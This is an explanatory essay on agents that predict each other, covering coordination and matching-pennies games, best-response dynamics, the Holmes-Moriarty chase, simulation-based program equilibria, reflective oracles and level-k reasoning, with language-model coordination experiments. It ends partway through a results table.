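# Agents that predict each other: when symmetric mutual prediction oscillates, deadlocks or converges

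## Two agents that predict each other

In a mutual prediction loop, each agent's action depends on its prediction of the other's action. Such loops arise wherever two parties have to act without first agreeing on what to do. Economists, roboticists and computer scientists study them mostly with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

Two robots, A and B, roll towards each other in a narrow corridor. Each has to pull over to the north or south wall, and they have no radio link. They pass and score 5 points each if they pick different walls, but block each other and score nothing if they pick the same one. A therefore needs to predict B's choice. But that choice depends on what B expects A to do, so A has to predict B's prediction of A, and B has the same problem. The scores come from an experiment in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent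 Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), in which pairs of agents built on a language model faced the same choice, with two lettered options in place of the walls.

If each robot predicted the other by running a complete copy of the other's program, that copy would need to run a copy of its own, and so on without end. Practical agents stop this recursion at some point. The crudest way is to assume that the other agent will repeat its last action, and even that rule produces a surprising range of behaviour.

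A best response is the action that works best given a prediction of what the other agent will do. If A predicts that B will take the north wall, A's best response is to take the south wall. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each agent, where no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. In one equilibrium A takes the north wall and B takes the south, and in another they take the opposite walls. In either case, both robots can predict each other correctly and have no reason to switch walls.

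A mixed strategy picks actions at random with fixed probabilities, such as choosing north 60% of the time. If agents can use mixed strategies, every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this standard result as the yardstick for their tests of language models in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*.

Symmetric agents have the same decision procedure, options and information, so swapping them changes nothing. Two robots with the same software and the same view of a corridor are symmetric, and if the software has no random element, both will move to the same wall. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two robots and two charging bays, each with room for one robot. If the robots are identical, they head for the same bay whatever strategy they share.

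### Three games

The corridor is a must-differ game, meaning both agents gain only if they choose different actions. Economists call this anti-coordination. Each cell lists A's score first and B's second.

| Must-differ game | B north | B south |
|---|---|---|
| A north | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |
| A south | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |

In another job, robot A has to hand robot B a parcel, and they can meet at the building's north door or its south door. This is a matching game, in which both agents gain only if they choose the same action.

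| Matching game | B north | B south |
|---|---|---|
| A north | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| A south | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

Suppose instead that A is chasing B. A wins if they turn up at the same door, and B wins if they don't. This game is called matching pennies.

| Matching pennies | B north | B south |
|---|---|---|
| A north | 5, −5 | −5, 5 |
| A south | −5, 5 | 5, −5 |

Swapping the words "north" and "south" for B only turns the matching game into the must-differ game, and vice versa. But the two games are very different for agents that think alike. Two identical robots that reason the same way will choose the same door when they need to match, but they will also choose the same wall when they need to differ. Sinishaw and colleagues therefore treat matching and differing as separate problems, and warn that success at matching may not carry over to differing.

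In every cell of the matching pennies table, one of the two players would do better by switching, so no pair of definite actions is a Nash equilibrium. The players also can't both predict correctly if each plays a best response to its prediction. If A is right about B, A wins, so B must have been wrong about A.

### Oscillation, deadlock and convergence

When a loop runs over many rounds, the agents may oscillate, which means they keep changing their actions in a repeating pattern. For example, both robots move to the south wall, then both move to the north, then back again. In a deadlock, the agents stay put and make no progress because each waits for or blocks the other.

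Mu and colleagues observed both deadlock and oscillation in the must-differ game. Their agents, which ran on Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B, played it fifteen times in a row, starting from a failed round. In one pairing, each agent predicted that the other would change its choice after a failure, so neither changed, and the pair scored 0 of a possible 75 points in each of the thirty runs. In other pairings, when the agents could see counts of each other's past choices and they failed, it was often because both switched back and forth together. Which of these happened depended on how each agent predicted the other, so nobody could have told from the payoffs alone.

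Such deadlocks also happen on roads. Qi and colleagues cite reports of driverless cars from a single company getting stuck facing one another at narrow junctions and in car parks. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) based a narrow-tunnel test on the same failure to break a tie, which they say has occurred among Waymo's robotaxis.

Convergence means that actions and predictions settle, but agents can settle on a bad outcome. In the parcel example, suppose the south door is so far out of the way that meeting there is worth only 1 point each, while meeting at the north door is still worth 5. If both robots have been going south, each correctly predicts that the other will go south again. Going north alone would score 0, so each goes south too. They have converged on a Nash equilibrium in which each earns 4 points less per round than if both went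 north. Better prediction would not help them, because their predictions are already accurate.

### Updating at once and updating in turn

Under the crude rule from earlier, each agent assumes that the other will repeat its last move and plays the best response to that move. Here, both agents update at the same moment. In the table, "N, S" means that A plays north and B plays south.

| Round | Must-differ, from N, N | Must-differ, from N, S | Matching, from N, S | Matching, from N, N | Matching pennies, from N, N |
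|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | N, N | N, S | N, S | N, N | N, N |
| 1 | S, S | N, S | S, N | N, N | N, S |
| 2 | N, N | N, S | N, S | N, N | S, S |
| 3 | S, S | N, S | S, N | N, N | S, N |
| 4 | N, N | N, S | N, S | N, N | N, N |

In the must-differ game, robots that start at the same wall keep switching walls together. If both start at the north wall, each expects the other to stay there and moves south, so they meet again. Their predictions are wrong in every round, and they never correct them because the rule ignores past errors. Robots that start at different walls stay where they are and pass each other every time. They run the same rule but are not symmetric agents, because each responds to a different last move.

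The matching game has the opposite outcomes. Robots that start at the same door stay there, but if they start at different doors, they swap forever, each arriving at the door the other has just left.

In matching pennies, A copies B's last move and B plays the opposite of A's last move. From any starting point, play cycles through all four combinations of moves, and the agents take turns winning. In every round after the first, exactly one agent predicts the other correctly, and that agent wins.

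If the agents update one at a time, with A first, the loop in the must-differ game ends after one move. Starting from N, N, A moves to the south wall, and B sees that north is now the right choice and stays. In the matching game, starting from N, S, A goes to B's door and both stay there. If B had moved first, they would have settled on the north door instead. Taking turns does not stop the cycle in matching pennies. A switches to match B, B switches away, and the pair keeps passing through the same four combinations in the same order.

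The outcome depends on the game, the starting point and the timing, and knowing two of them may not be enough to predict it. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) point out in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* that agents that update in turn must coordinate on the order, whereas agents that update simultaneously don't need to. To take turns, two identical robots in a corridor would have to settle who goes first, which is another must-differ game.

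Endless flipping also occurs in games with much larger tables of random payoffs. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues studied potential games, in which all players in effect try to raise the same quantity, as both robots do in the matching and must-differ games. They proved that two players who update at the same time, and who have enough actions to choose from, will very probably end up flipping between two joint actions forever. If those are (a, b) and (a′, b′), then (a, b′) and (a′, b) are both Nash equilibria. Each player is doing its half of an equilibrium, but the halves belong to different equilibria, as in the corridor. With probability at least 1 − ε, the flipping begins within log ε / log(3/4) rounds, which is about 16 rounds for a probability of 99%. In their simulations with three or more players, play mostly reached a Nash equilibrium, and did so more reliably as the number of actions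 grew, so endless flipping seems to be mainly a problem for pairs.

Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, let two players take turns instead. When both have the same payoffs, play always settles at an equilibrium in definite actions. A game with n actions per player has n²/(2n − 1) of these equilibria on average, or about five when n is ten. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average is (n!)²/(2n − 1)!, which is two thirds when n is two and about 1/9,000 when n is ten. Turn-by-turn play in a large zero-sum game therefore almost always ends up cycling, as it does in matching pennies.

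Random payoffs represent real encounters poorly, because real encounters have structure that an agent could exploit. But turn-taking and simultaneous play also produce different results in models with more structure. In *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018), neighbours in a network repeatedly revise their proposals to one another. The proposals always converge if the neighbours revise one at a time, but may cycle if they all revise at once.

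With more than two players, the order of turns affects whether play reaches an equilibrium. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (2021) compares a fixed rotation with a random order. Under the fixed rotation, the share of games in which play reaches an equilibrium where no player randomises falls towards zero as the number of players or actions grows. Under the random order, play reaches such an equilibrium in nearly every large game that has one.

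### Holmes and Moriarty

Oskar Morgenstern brought the loop into economics with a chase from Arthur Conan Doyle's detective stories. Sherlock Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where a boat leaves for the Continent. As the train pulls out, he sees his enemy, Professor Moriarty, on the platform. Moriarty can hire a special train and catch up. The only stop on the way is Canterbury, and if both men get out at the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes. Their game is matching pennies, with Moriarty as the player who wants to match.

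In Lit2Go's online edition of *The Final Problem*, Holmes predicts Moriarty by asking what he would do himself, which is to hire a special train and make for the boat. Holmes therefore gets out at Canterbury, hides and watches the train rush past. "There are limits, you see, to our friend's intelligence," he remarks, and adds that Moriarty should have deduced what Holmes would deduce. But if Moriarty had done so, he would have stopped at Canterbury, and if Holmes had foreseen that, he would have stayed on to Dover. The story doesn't explain why the reasoning stops where it does.

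Morgenstern used the episode in a 1928 book on the near impossibility of economic forecasting, and returned to the problem in a 1935 paper on perfect foresight. The paper, as quoted in *Oskar Morgenstern* on the history of mathematics archive MacTutor, describes an "endless chain of reciprocally conjectural reactions and counter-reactions". Morgenstern held that only an arbitrary decision, never knowledge, can break the chain. After he gave a talk on the paper in Vienna, the mathematician Eduard Čech told him that John von Neumann had addressed similar questions in 1928. Morgenstern and von Neumann met at Princeton in 1939 and published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944.

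Their answer to the chase was a mixed strategy. The economist Michael Carter reproduces their payoffs, which are Moriarty's scores, in a short critique, Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*:

| Moriarty's score | Holmes to Dover | Holmes to Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty to Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

If Moriarty goes on to Dover with probability p, his average score is 100p − 50(1 − p) when Holmes goes to Dover and 100(1 − p) when Holmes gets out at Canterbury. Both scores equal 40 at p = 0.6. At any other value of p, Holmes could hold Moriarty below 40 by choosing the station that suits him better. By the same calculation, Holmes should go to Dover with probability 0.4. The men then meet at Dover with probability 0.6 × 0.4 and at Canterbury with probability 0.4 × 0.6, so Holmes has a 48% chance of dying. He has a 16% chance of reaching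 the Continent and a 36% chance of slipping away at Canterbury.

Even if Moriarty knows these odds, and Holmes knows that he does, neither can gain by reasoning one step further, because the other has not settled on a definite action to guess. In a sense, von Neumann kept Morgenstern's arbitrary decision and calculated the right odds for it.

The pair did make one mistake, in a footnote that describes Holmes as already 48% dead when the train leaves London. Carter objects that this confuses the odds before the journey with its result, since Holmes will end up either alive or dead. The objection is fair. Holmes's mixed strategy gives him the best odds he can guarantee, and against an equally careful Moriarty he would still die on nearly half of all such journeys. Carter also argues that Conan Doyle's story contains no error of game theory, because getting out at Canterbury is the likelier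 of the two actions that the mixed strategy allows.

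## Simulations that contain each other

The most direct way for robot A to predict robot B is to run B's program and see which wall it picks. This works perfectly if A has B's source code and B chooses without considering A. It fails if B decides by running A's program, because each simulation then starts another and none ever picks a wall. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give this as one reason agents that can read each other's code can't simply predict the opponent and play a best response.

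Faster hardware doesn't help. Suppose A picks a wall after m steps of computation and B after n steps. Simulating a program step by step takes at least as many steps as running it, and A then needs at least one more step to make its own choice, so m is larger than n. B also simulates A, so by the same argument n is larger than m, and no finite numbers satisfy both conditions.

This argument does not depend on the payoffs. Two robots trying to let each other pass get stuck as surely as two enemies would. From the outside they look deadlocked, because both stay in the corridor and keep computing.

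### The predictor and the avoider

Philosophers argued about this regress in the 1960s, as a question about free choice. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) claimed that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, however much psychologists learn. In his set-up, a predictor tries to infer from some information which of several options a person will choose. The person, whom his critics called the avoider, wants above all to prove the prediction wrong. The avoider has the same information as the predictor and enough time to work out what follows from it.

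Suppose the information implies that the avoider will take the first option. The avoider works this out too and takes a different one. So the information implied either a false prediction or none. The two are playing matching pennies, with the predictor as the player who wants to match.

The avoider could also choose at random, but Scriven thought copying the prediction was better. A random choice among n options still leaves the predictor a 1 in n chance of guessing correctly, while an avoider who knows the prediction can always make it false. He thought the argument also applied to computers, because it is easy to program one to act against a prediction. Such a machine could follow exact laws, and an observer could explain its choice afterwards, but nobody could have predicted it.

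Reversing the forecast to allow for the avoider's contrariness does not help the predictor. As Lewis and Richardson explained in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), however many times the predictor revises its forecast, the avoider copies the final result and acts against it. Their own objection was about computing time. The predictor must be able to finish its calculation, or its failure shows only that it was too slow, and the avoider must be able to finish copying that calculation. But the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does.

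Lewis and Richardson called the assumption that the predictor and the avoider can both finish against each other the Compatibility Premise, and they saw no reason to accept it. If the predictor finishes and the avoider doesn't, the prediction comes true. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess. For any avoider, some predictor has enough computing power to finish, and for any predictor, some avoider does. It doesn't follow that both can have enough at once. Unlimited time would not fix the argument either. If one of them ever finished, the other could too, and the premise would be true. So if the premise is false, neither ever finishes.

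For programs that predict each other by simulation, Lewis and Richardson are right, since the step count above shows that Scriven's premise is false. His claim still holds in a weaker form, which they accept: for any predictor, there could be an avoider that it can't predict. But this depends on which of the two has more computing power, and it doesn't make any particular person or machine unpredictable.

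Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, raised the problem for game theory, which often assumes perfectly rational players. He imagined the players as Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that exchange full descriptions of themselves before the game. In a passage quoted in *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015), he granted that such a machine can predict any opponent perfectly, but not while it is also playing the game. He wrote that perfect rationality is, in this sense, an unattainable ideal.

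### Comparing code instead of running it

An agent can learn something from another agent's source code without running it. Economists and computer scientists study this with program games, in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
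|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player scores 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

The simplest program that escapes this trap checks whether the other program's text is identical to its own. It cooperates if so and defects otherwise. It always halts, because it only compares two texts. If both players submit it, both score 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched scores at most 1, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium.

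Several authors found this program from the 1980s onwards, and in 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz extended the idea to other games. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate his result in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. It covers any outcome that the players could produce by choosing their strategies independently. If such an outcome gives each player at least as much as that player could get when all the others try to hold its score down, some set of programs makes it an equilibrium. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems.

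These equilibria are very brittle. Cooper and colleagues point out that if two programmers write slightly different versions of the copy-checker, the versions will defect against each other, even though they work in the same way. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds that use open-source AI systems to manage their money. Both funds would do better if both gave to fight climate change, but each is tempted to spend its money on its own town. Each system may need code specific to its fund's causes, in which case the two programs would never be identical.

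### Simulation with a way out

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) returns to simulation and gives the program a random chance to stop simulating. Its grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability e. Otherwise it runs the other player's program, with grounded FairBot as the opponent, and copies the result. This is a version of tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that copies the other player's last move, except that the move it copies happens in a simulation.

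When two of these programs meet, A's may run B's, which may run A's again, but each run ends the chain with probability e. The chance that a chain lasts more than n runs is (1 − e)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. At e = 0.05, fewer than 1 chain in 100 lasts more than 100 runs. The average number of runs, counting the real one, is 1/e, which is 20 at e = 0.05 and 100 at the 1% that Conitzer and Oesterheld use. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier program copies the one it ran, so the real program also cooperates, however long the chain is.

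It isn't obvious that this arrangement is stable, because a player might submit a program that takes advantage of the other's willingness to cooperate. Suppose B submits a program that defects with probability q. Defecting gains B 1 point each time. But A's grounded program simulates B with probability 1 − e, and then it sees a defection with probability q and copies it, which costs B 3 points. B's average score is therefore:

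3 + q − 3(1 − e)q = 3 − (2 − 3e)q

B can't get more than 3 this way unless e is above 2/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives this limit. At e = 0.05, a program that always defects scores only 1.15. B's program also can't cooperate only when A simulates it, because it receives the same input in a simulation as in the real game.

A larger e shortens the chain and reduces the computation, but the grounded program also cooperates with probability e against a program that always defects, and gets nothing in return. A fixed limit on the number of nested steps would also end the chain, but the outcome would then depend on how many steps each agent takes.

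The grounded program reacts only to what the other program does, so it doesn't matter how that program is written. It can even play against a large neural network whose code a reader can learn almost nothing from, provided it can run the network.

### Proving what the other will do

A program can also look for a proof that the other one will cooperate with it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) developed this approach. Its basic program searches for such a proof from the axioms of arithmetic, cooperates if it finds one, and defects if not.

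Two such programs cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem, although it looks as if they should deadlock, each waiting for proof that the other will go first. If the statement "both programs cooperate" has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so the statement is true. This follows from the source code, so the axioms prove that if the statement is provable, then it is true. Löb's theorem says that whenever the axioms prove this about a statement, they also prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

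No computer can search every possible proof, but Oesterheld notes that the method still works if the program looks only at proofs up to some length, such as a million characters. He also proved that the grounded program and three kinds of proof-searching program all cooperate with each other, as long as e and one program's threshold are set suitably. The copy-checker cooperates with none of them. So designers who want cooperation don't need to agree on one program, or even one method. According to Cooper and colleagues, the main practical difficulty is that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a program such as a large neural network.

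### A predictor that sometimes answers at random

The methods so far avoid the need for a perfect predictor. Fallenstein and colleagues instead worked out what properties a predictor would need to handle an avoider. Their reflective oracle is an imaginary device that programs can query about other programs, including those that use the same oracle. Each query has the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

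An avoider is then a short program that asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong, because the program would always output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half. The oracle is allowed to answer at random in that case, so there is no contradiction.

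Scriven thought that an avoider could defeat statistical predictions just as easily. If the predictor concludes that the avoider will choose from some group of options r% of the time, he wrote, the avoider can do so (100 − r)% of the time. This rule fails when r is 50, because it makes the prediction come true, but the avoider could still break a published forecast of 50% by choosing the same option every time. The oracle avoids this problem because it reports only which side of a threshold the probability falls on.

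In a game, each agent asks the oracle which of its actions will earn more, and takes that action. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that the agents then play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads to it. In matching pennies, both agents choose each action half the time. The randomness comes from the oracle rather than from the agents, because no definite answer would be consistent.

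An ordinary oracle, which can tell whether any normal program will ever stop, would not be enough, because the opponent could have one too, and such an oracle can't in general predict programs that use it. Reflective oracles avoid that problem, but nobody can simply build one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a computer could keep revising its answers until they settled on the right ones, though it might never know that they had settled. The paper also concedes that it is hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. This is a serious gap, since different oracles can lead to different equilibria. In the corridor, two agents with different oracles could easily meet at the north wall because each agent's oracle puts it there.

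### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

The grounded program may never finish when there are more than two players. If it simulated both of its opponents, each of those would simulate two more, and the number of simulations could grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues calculated that if e is below one half, the probability that the process ever ends is at most e/(1 − e), or about 5% at e = 0.05.

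Each program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random. This is enough in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where everyone can punish a defection by defecting. It isn't enough if a player has to single out the culprit, because an opponent that defects in the simulation may only be punishing the third player.

Cooper and colleagues made the programs halt by having each one fix the depth of its simulations before it starts. Each program goes through a list of random numbers until it reaches one below e, and the count of numbers before that one is its time step. At time step 0, it acts at once. At any later step, it simulates all the programs at every earlier step by giving them the same list with some numbers removed from the start. The simulated programs are always at an earlier step than the program that runs them, so the process must end. But the programs repeat many simulations,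 and when e is small, their average running time is infinite, even though they finish with probability 1. If they store and reuse earlier results, the average becomes finite and grows only moderately as e shrinks.

What these programs can achieve depends on whether they share their random numbers. If they do, they can sustain any outcome that gives every player strictly more than the others could force it down to. If each program draws its own numbers, they can't sustain all of these outcomes. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14 and leaves them with nothing. Any pirate can also hire a lawyer, and if two of them do, everyone gets 9. To deter a pirate from defecting, both of the others must hire lawyers.

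With shared numbers, the other two see the same simulated defection and can respond together. With separate numbers, the first pirate could start defecting at time step t, the latest step that it reaches at least three quarters of the time. Simulations only show earlier steps, so the second pirate can notice the defection only from step t + 1. For the threat to deter the first pirate, the second would have to reach step t + 1 at least three quarters of the time. But then the second pirate could defect from that step onwards, and to deter that, the first would have to reach step t + 2 at least three quarters of the time. This is impossible, because t was the latest step that the first pirate reached that often. The argument covers every program that uses the others' code only by running it and doesn't use failure to halt as a threat.

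Separate random numbers are enough in games where each player's score is the sum of the effects of everyone's actions. The prisoner's dilemma is one of these games, because cooperating always lowers the cooperator's score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 3. The corridor is not one of them, because the value of going north depends entirely on where the other robot goes.

Agents could also watch one simulation together. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, imagine a device that shows both agents a simulation of themselves playing the game. The simulated agents have the same device, so they first watch a simulation too. Each simulation has a small chance, say 1%, of not starting. When one doesn't start, the innermost pair acts without seeing anything, the next pair sees what they did and acts, and so on up to the real agents.

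A single simulation would not help agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because agents who had watched it would know they were real and would defect. With nested simulations, an agent that has watched seven rounds can't tell whether it is real or part of an eighth round that someone else is watching. If the chance of refusal is 1%, the probability that it is real is also 1%. Defecting would most likely only show the agents watching it that it can't be trusted. Both agents can therefore keep to a policy of cooperating unless they have seen a defection.

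Kovarik and colleagues proved that this set-up is strategically equivalent to repeating the game with a 1% chance of stopping after each round. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round, and the real game to the last.

The equivalence means that the bad equilibria of repeated games carry over along with the good ones. Both agents may still defect every time, or one may force the other to accept an unfair deal, such as letting the first agent defect unpunished whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect players would agree to use the device only if it left them all better off. That seems reasonable, but it assumes the players know in advance which equilibrium they will get.

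### The grounded program in the corridor

One might expect the grounded program to work even better for the robots in the corridor, since they have no reason to cheat each other. The following calculations are new, not published results. Both robots run the same program, adapted to a game in which they must choose different walls. With probability e, a robot goes north. Otherwise, it simulates the other robot and takes the wall opposite the one chosen in the simulation.

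The program halts for the same reason as before, but now the length of the chain matters. If a robot goes north outright, the chain has one run. If there are two runs, the simulated robot goes north and the real one goes south. With three runs, the real robot goes north again. In general, a robot goes north if its chain has an odd number of runs and south if it has an even number. The probabilities are:

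- odd, so north: e + e(1 − e)² + e(1 − e)⁴ + … = 1/(2 − e)
- even, so south: (1 − e)/(2 − e)

If the robots draw their random numbers independently, they pass each other when one chain is odd and the other is even. This happens with probability 2(1 − e)/(2 − e)², which is 49.97% at e = 0.05. Two robots that each tossed a coin would pass slightly more often, 50% of the time, without the average of 20 program runs per robot that the simulations take.

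A responds to a simulated B whose random numbers differ from the real B's, so A may correctly do the opposite of the simulated B and still drive straight at the real one. This mismatch did no harm in the prisoner's dilemma, because every chain ended in cooperation regardless of length.

Sharing the random numbers makes things worse. If the same draws end both chains at the same depth, both chains are odd or both are even, so the chains halt but the robots still collide every time. The copy-checker doesn't help either, because a robot that finds the other has identical code still doesn't know which of them should go north.

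The robots would pass every time if their programs differed slightly. Suppose that when they act without simulating, A goes north and B goes south. If A's chain has odd length, it ends with A's own program going north, and an even number of reversals leaves A at the north wall. If the chain has even length, it ends with B's program going south, and an odd number of reversals again puts A at the north wall. By the same reasoning, B always goes south. But someone first has to decide which robot gets which program, and after that the robots could drive to their walls without simulating anything.

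A reflective oracle doesn't solve this problem. If both robots ask it exactly the same question, it has to answer yes with the same probability each time, and Fallenstein and colleagues assume that separate answers are independent. In the corridor's only Nash equilibrium where both robots have the same odds, each goes north half the time, so they still collide in half of their meetings.

Joint simulation does much better if the robots can toss coins. Suppose each pair picks walls by coin toss until one pair picks different walls, and every later pair keeps those choices. Each robot can see which wall its own counterpart took, which tells the two robots apart. The real robots collide only if both got the same result on every toss in the stack. With a chance e of refusal, this has probability e/(1 + e), or just under 1% at e = 0.01.

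## Reasoning a fixed number of steps ahead

Another way to end the regress is to stop after a fixed number of steps. Robot A could predict what B would do out of habit, respond to that and stop there. Economists call this level-k reasoning. The reasoning depth, k, is the number of nested steps of "the other thinks that I think" an agent carries out before it acts.

A level-0 agent follows a simple habit, such as keeping to the north wall or picking at random, without predicting the other agent. A level-1 agent assumes that the other agent is at level 0 and plays the best response to that habit. A level-2 agent plays the best response to a level-1 agent, and so on. If a(k) is the action at level k, and BR means "best response to", then a(k) = BR(a(k − 1)).

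This procedure always halts, but two agents that use it can't both be right about each other's depth, because each assumes that it is exactly one step ahead of the other. For example, an agent at level 3 assumes that the other is at level 2, and an agent at level 2 assumes that the other is at level 1.

### The guessing game

Dale Stahl, Paul Wilson and Rosemarie Nagel used this idea in the mid-1990s to explain how people play unfamiliar games. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Nagel had groups of 15 to 18 people each write down a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average won 20 German marks, or about $13.

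If level-0 players pick at random, their average is 50. A level-1 player guesses two thirds of 50, which is 33.3. A level-2 player guesses two thirds of that, 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. The guess at level k is 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which falls below 1 at level 10. Each extra step brings the guess closer to the only Nash equilibrium, in which everyone chooses 0.

Most people reason only a few steps ahead. The average first guess in Nagel's experiment was 36.7, and nobody chose 0. Nearly half of the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. Nagel reports that Stahl and Wilson found much the same in games with small payoff tables, where people reasoned one or two steps ahead or played a Nash equilibrium.

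Two thirds of 36.7 is about 24.5, so the level-2 guess of 22.2 would have come close to winning, while the equilibrium guess of 0 would have been far off. Reasoning many steps ahead helps only if the other players do it too.

### A mixture of depths

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, objected that level-k players become worse predictors as they go deeper. A level-7 player assumes that everyone else is at level 6, when hardly anyone is. In their cognitive hierarchy model, a player at depth k instead expects a mixture of all the lower depths, in their true proportions. The player's only mistake is to overlook people who reason as deeply or more deeply. The share of players at depth k follows a Poisson distribution:

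f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

Here τ is the average depth. If τ is 1.5, about 22% of players are at depth 0, 33% at depth 1, 25% at depth 2, 13% at depth 3 and 7% deeper. A depth-2 player then expects 40% of the others to be at depth 0 and 60% at depth 1, for an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so the depth-2 player guesses 26.7 instead of 22.2. At greater depths, guesses level off at about 22.3 rather than approaching 0. This is two thirds of the whole population's average and therefore the winning number.

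*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) places the two models at opposite ends of one scale. At one end, players give every lower depth of reasoning its true weight, and at the other they consider only the depth directly below their own.

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 groups that had played guessing games. The mean was 1.61 and the median 1.3, but the estimate was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. Raising the prize from $1 to $4 a round roughly doubled the estimate. The median of 60 estimates from other kinds of game was 1.55, and they suggest 1.5 as a reasonable default for a new game.

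### The parity rule

In the corridor, where the robots must choose different walls, extra depth doesn't make their choices converge. Suppose both go north by habit. A level-1 robot expects the other to go north, so it goes south. A level-2 robot expects the other to go south, so it goes north again.

| Reasoning depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess in the guessing game | 50 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 14.8 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
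| Wall in the corridor | north | south | north | south | north | north |

Robots at even depths go north and robots at odd depths go south, so two robots pass each other only if their depths differ by an odd number. Two robots at depth 1 collide, and so do two at depth 100. If an engineer increases both robots' depths by one, they still collide, but at the other wall. Increasing only one robot's depth by one would prevent the collision, but the same change would make a pair that already works collide.

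The parity rule depends on the robots having the same habit. If A's habit is to go north and B's is to go south, each keeps to its habit at every depth, and they always pass. In the matching game, where the robots have to meet at a door, two robots with the same habit meet whatever their depths, because the best response to "north" is "north". If their habits differ, they meet only if their depths differ by an odd number. If level-0 robots toss a coin, a level-1 robot has no reason to prefer either wall, so the theory predicts that the robots do no better than chance.

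In matching pennies, a player who reasons exactly one step deeper than the opponent always wins, because that player's prediction is correct. The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* gives an example from M. M. Kaye's novel *The Far Pavilions*. Winter is coming, and Ash is fleeing along a road that runs north to the Himalayas and south to a warmer climate. His mentor tells him to ride north because the pursuers will be sure that he has gone south. The pursuers treat Ash as a level-1 player who simply prefers warmth, so they are at level 2 and the mentor's advice is at level 3, and Ash escapes. The survey mentions only one plausible level-4 character in fiction, in a spy novel.

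### Language-model agents at different depths

Mu and colleagues built agents with reasoning depths of 0, 1 and 2 for the must-differ game described earlier, in which each agent can earn up to 75 points. A depth-0 agent responds only to the state of the game. A deeper agent uses the language model to predict what a partner one step shallower would do, then chooses an action to fit that prediction.

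When the agents see only each other's last move, a depth-0 agent acts as if its partner will repeat that move, so after a collision it switches. A depth-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays. A depth-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Every pair started from a collision, because two agents that choose different options at first tend to keep them.

Mu and colleagues also tested three tasks that were more complex. In two of them, the agents had to cross a small grid to separate targets without entering the same square or swapping places. In the narrower grid, one agent had to back away from its target to let the other through. The third task came from the cooking video game Overcooked. The agents had to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it, in a symmetrical kitchen where neither had an obvious job. Lower times are better, and a failed run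 counts as the maximum time. Where the two agents' depths differ, the figures here average the results with each agent as player 1.

| Depths | Must-differ game, last move visible (points) | Must-differ game, counts of past moves visible (points) | Wider grid (steps, limit 30) | Narrower grid (steps, limit 30) | Overcooked (steps, limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
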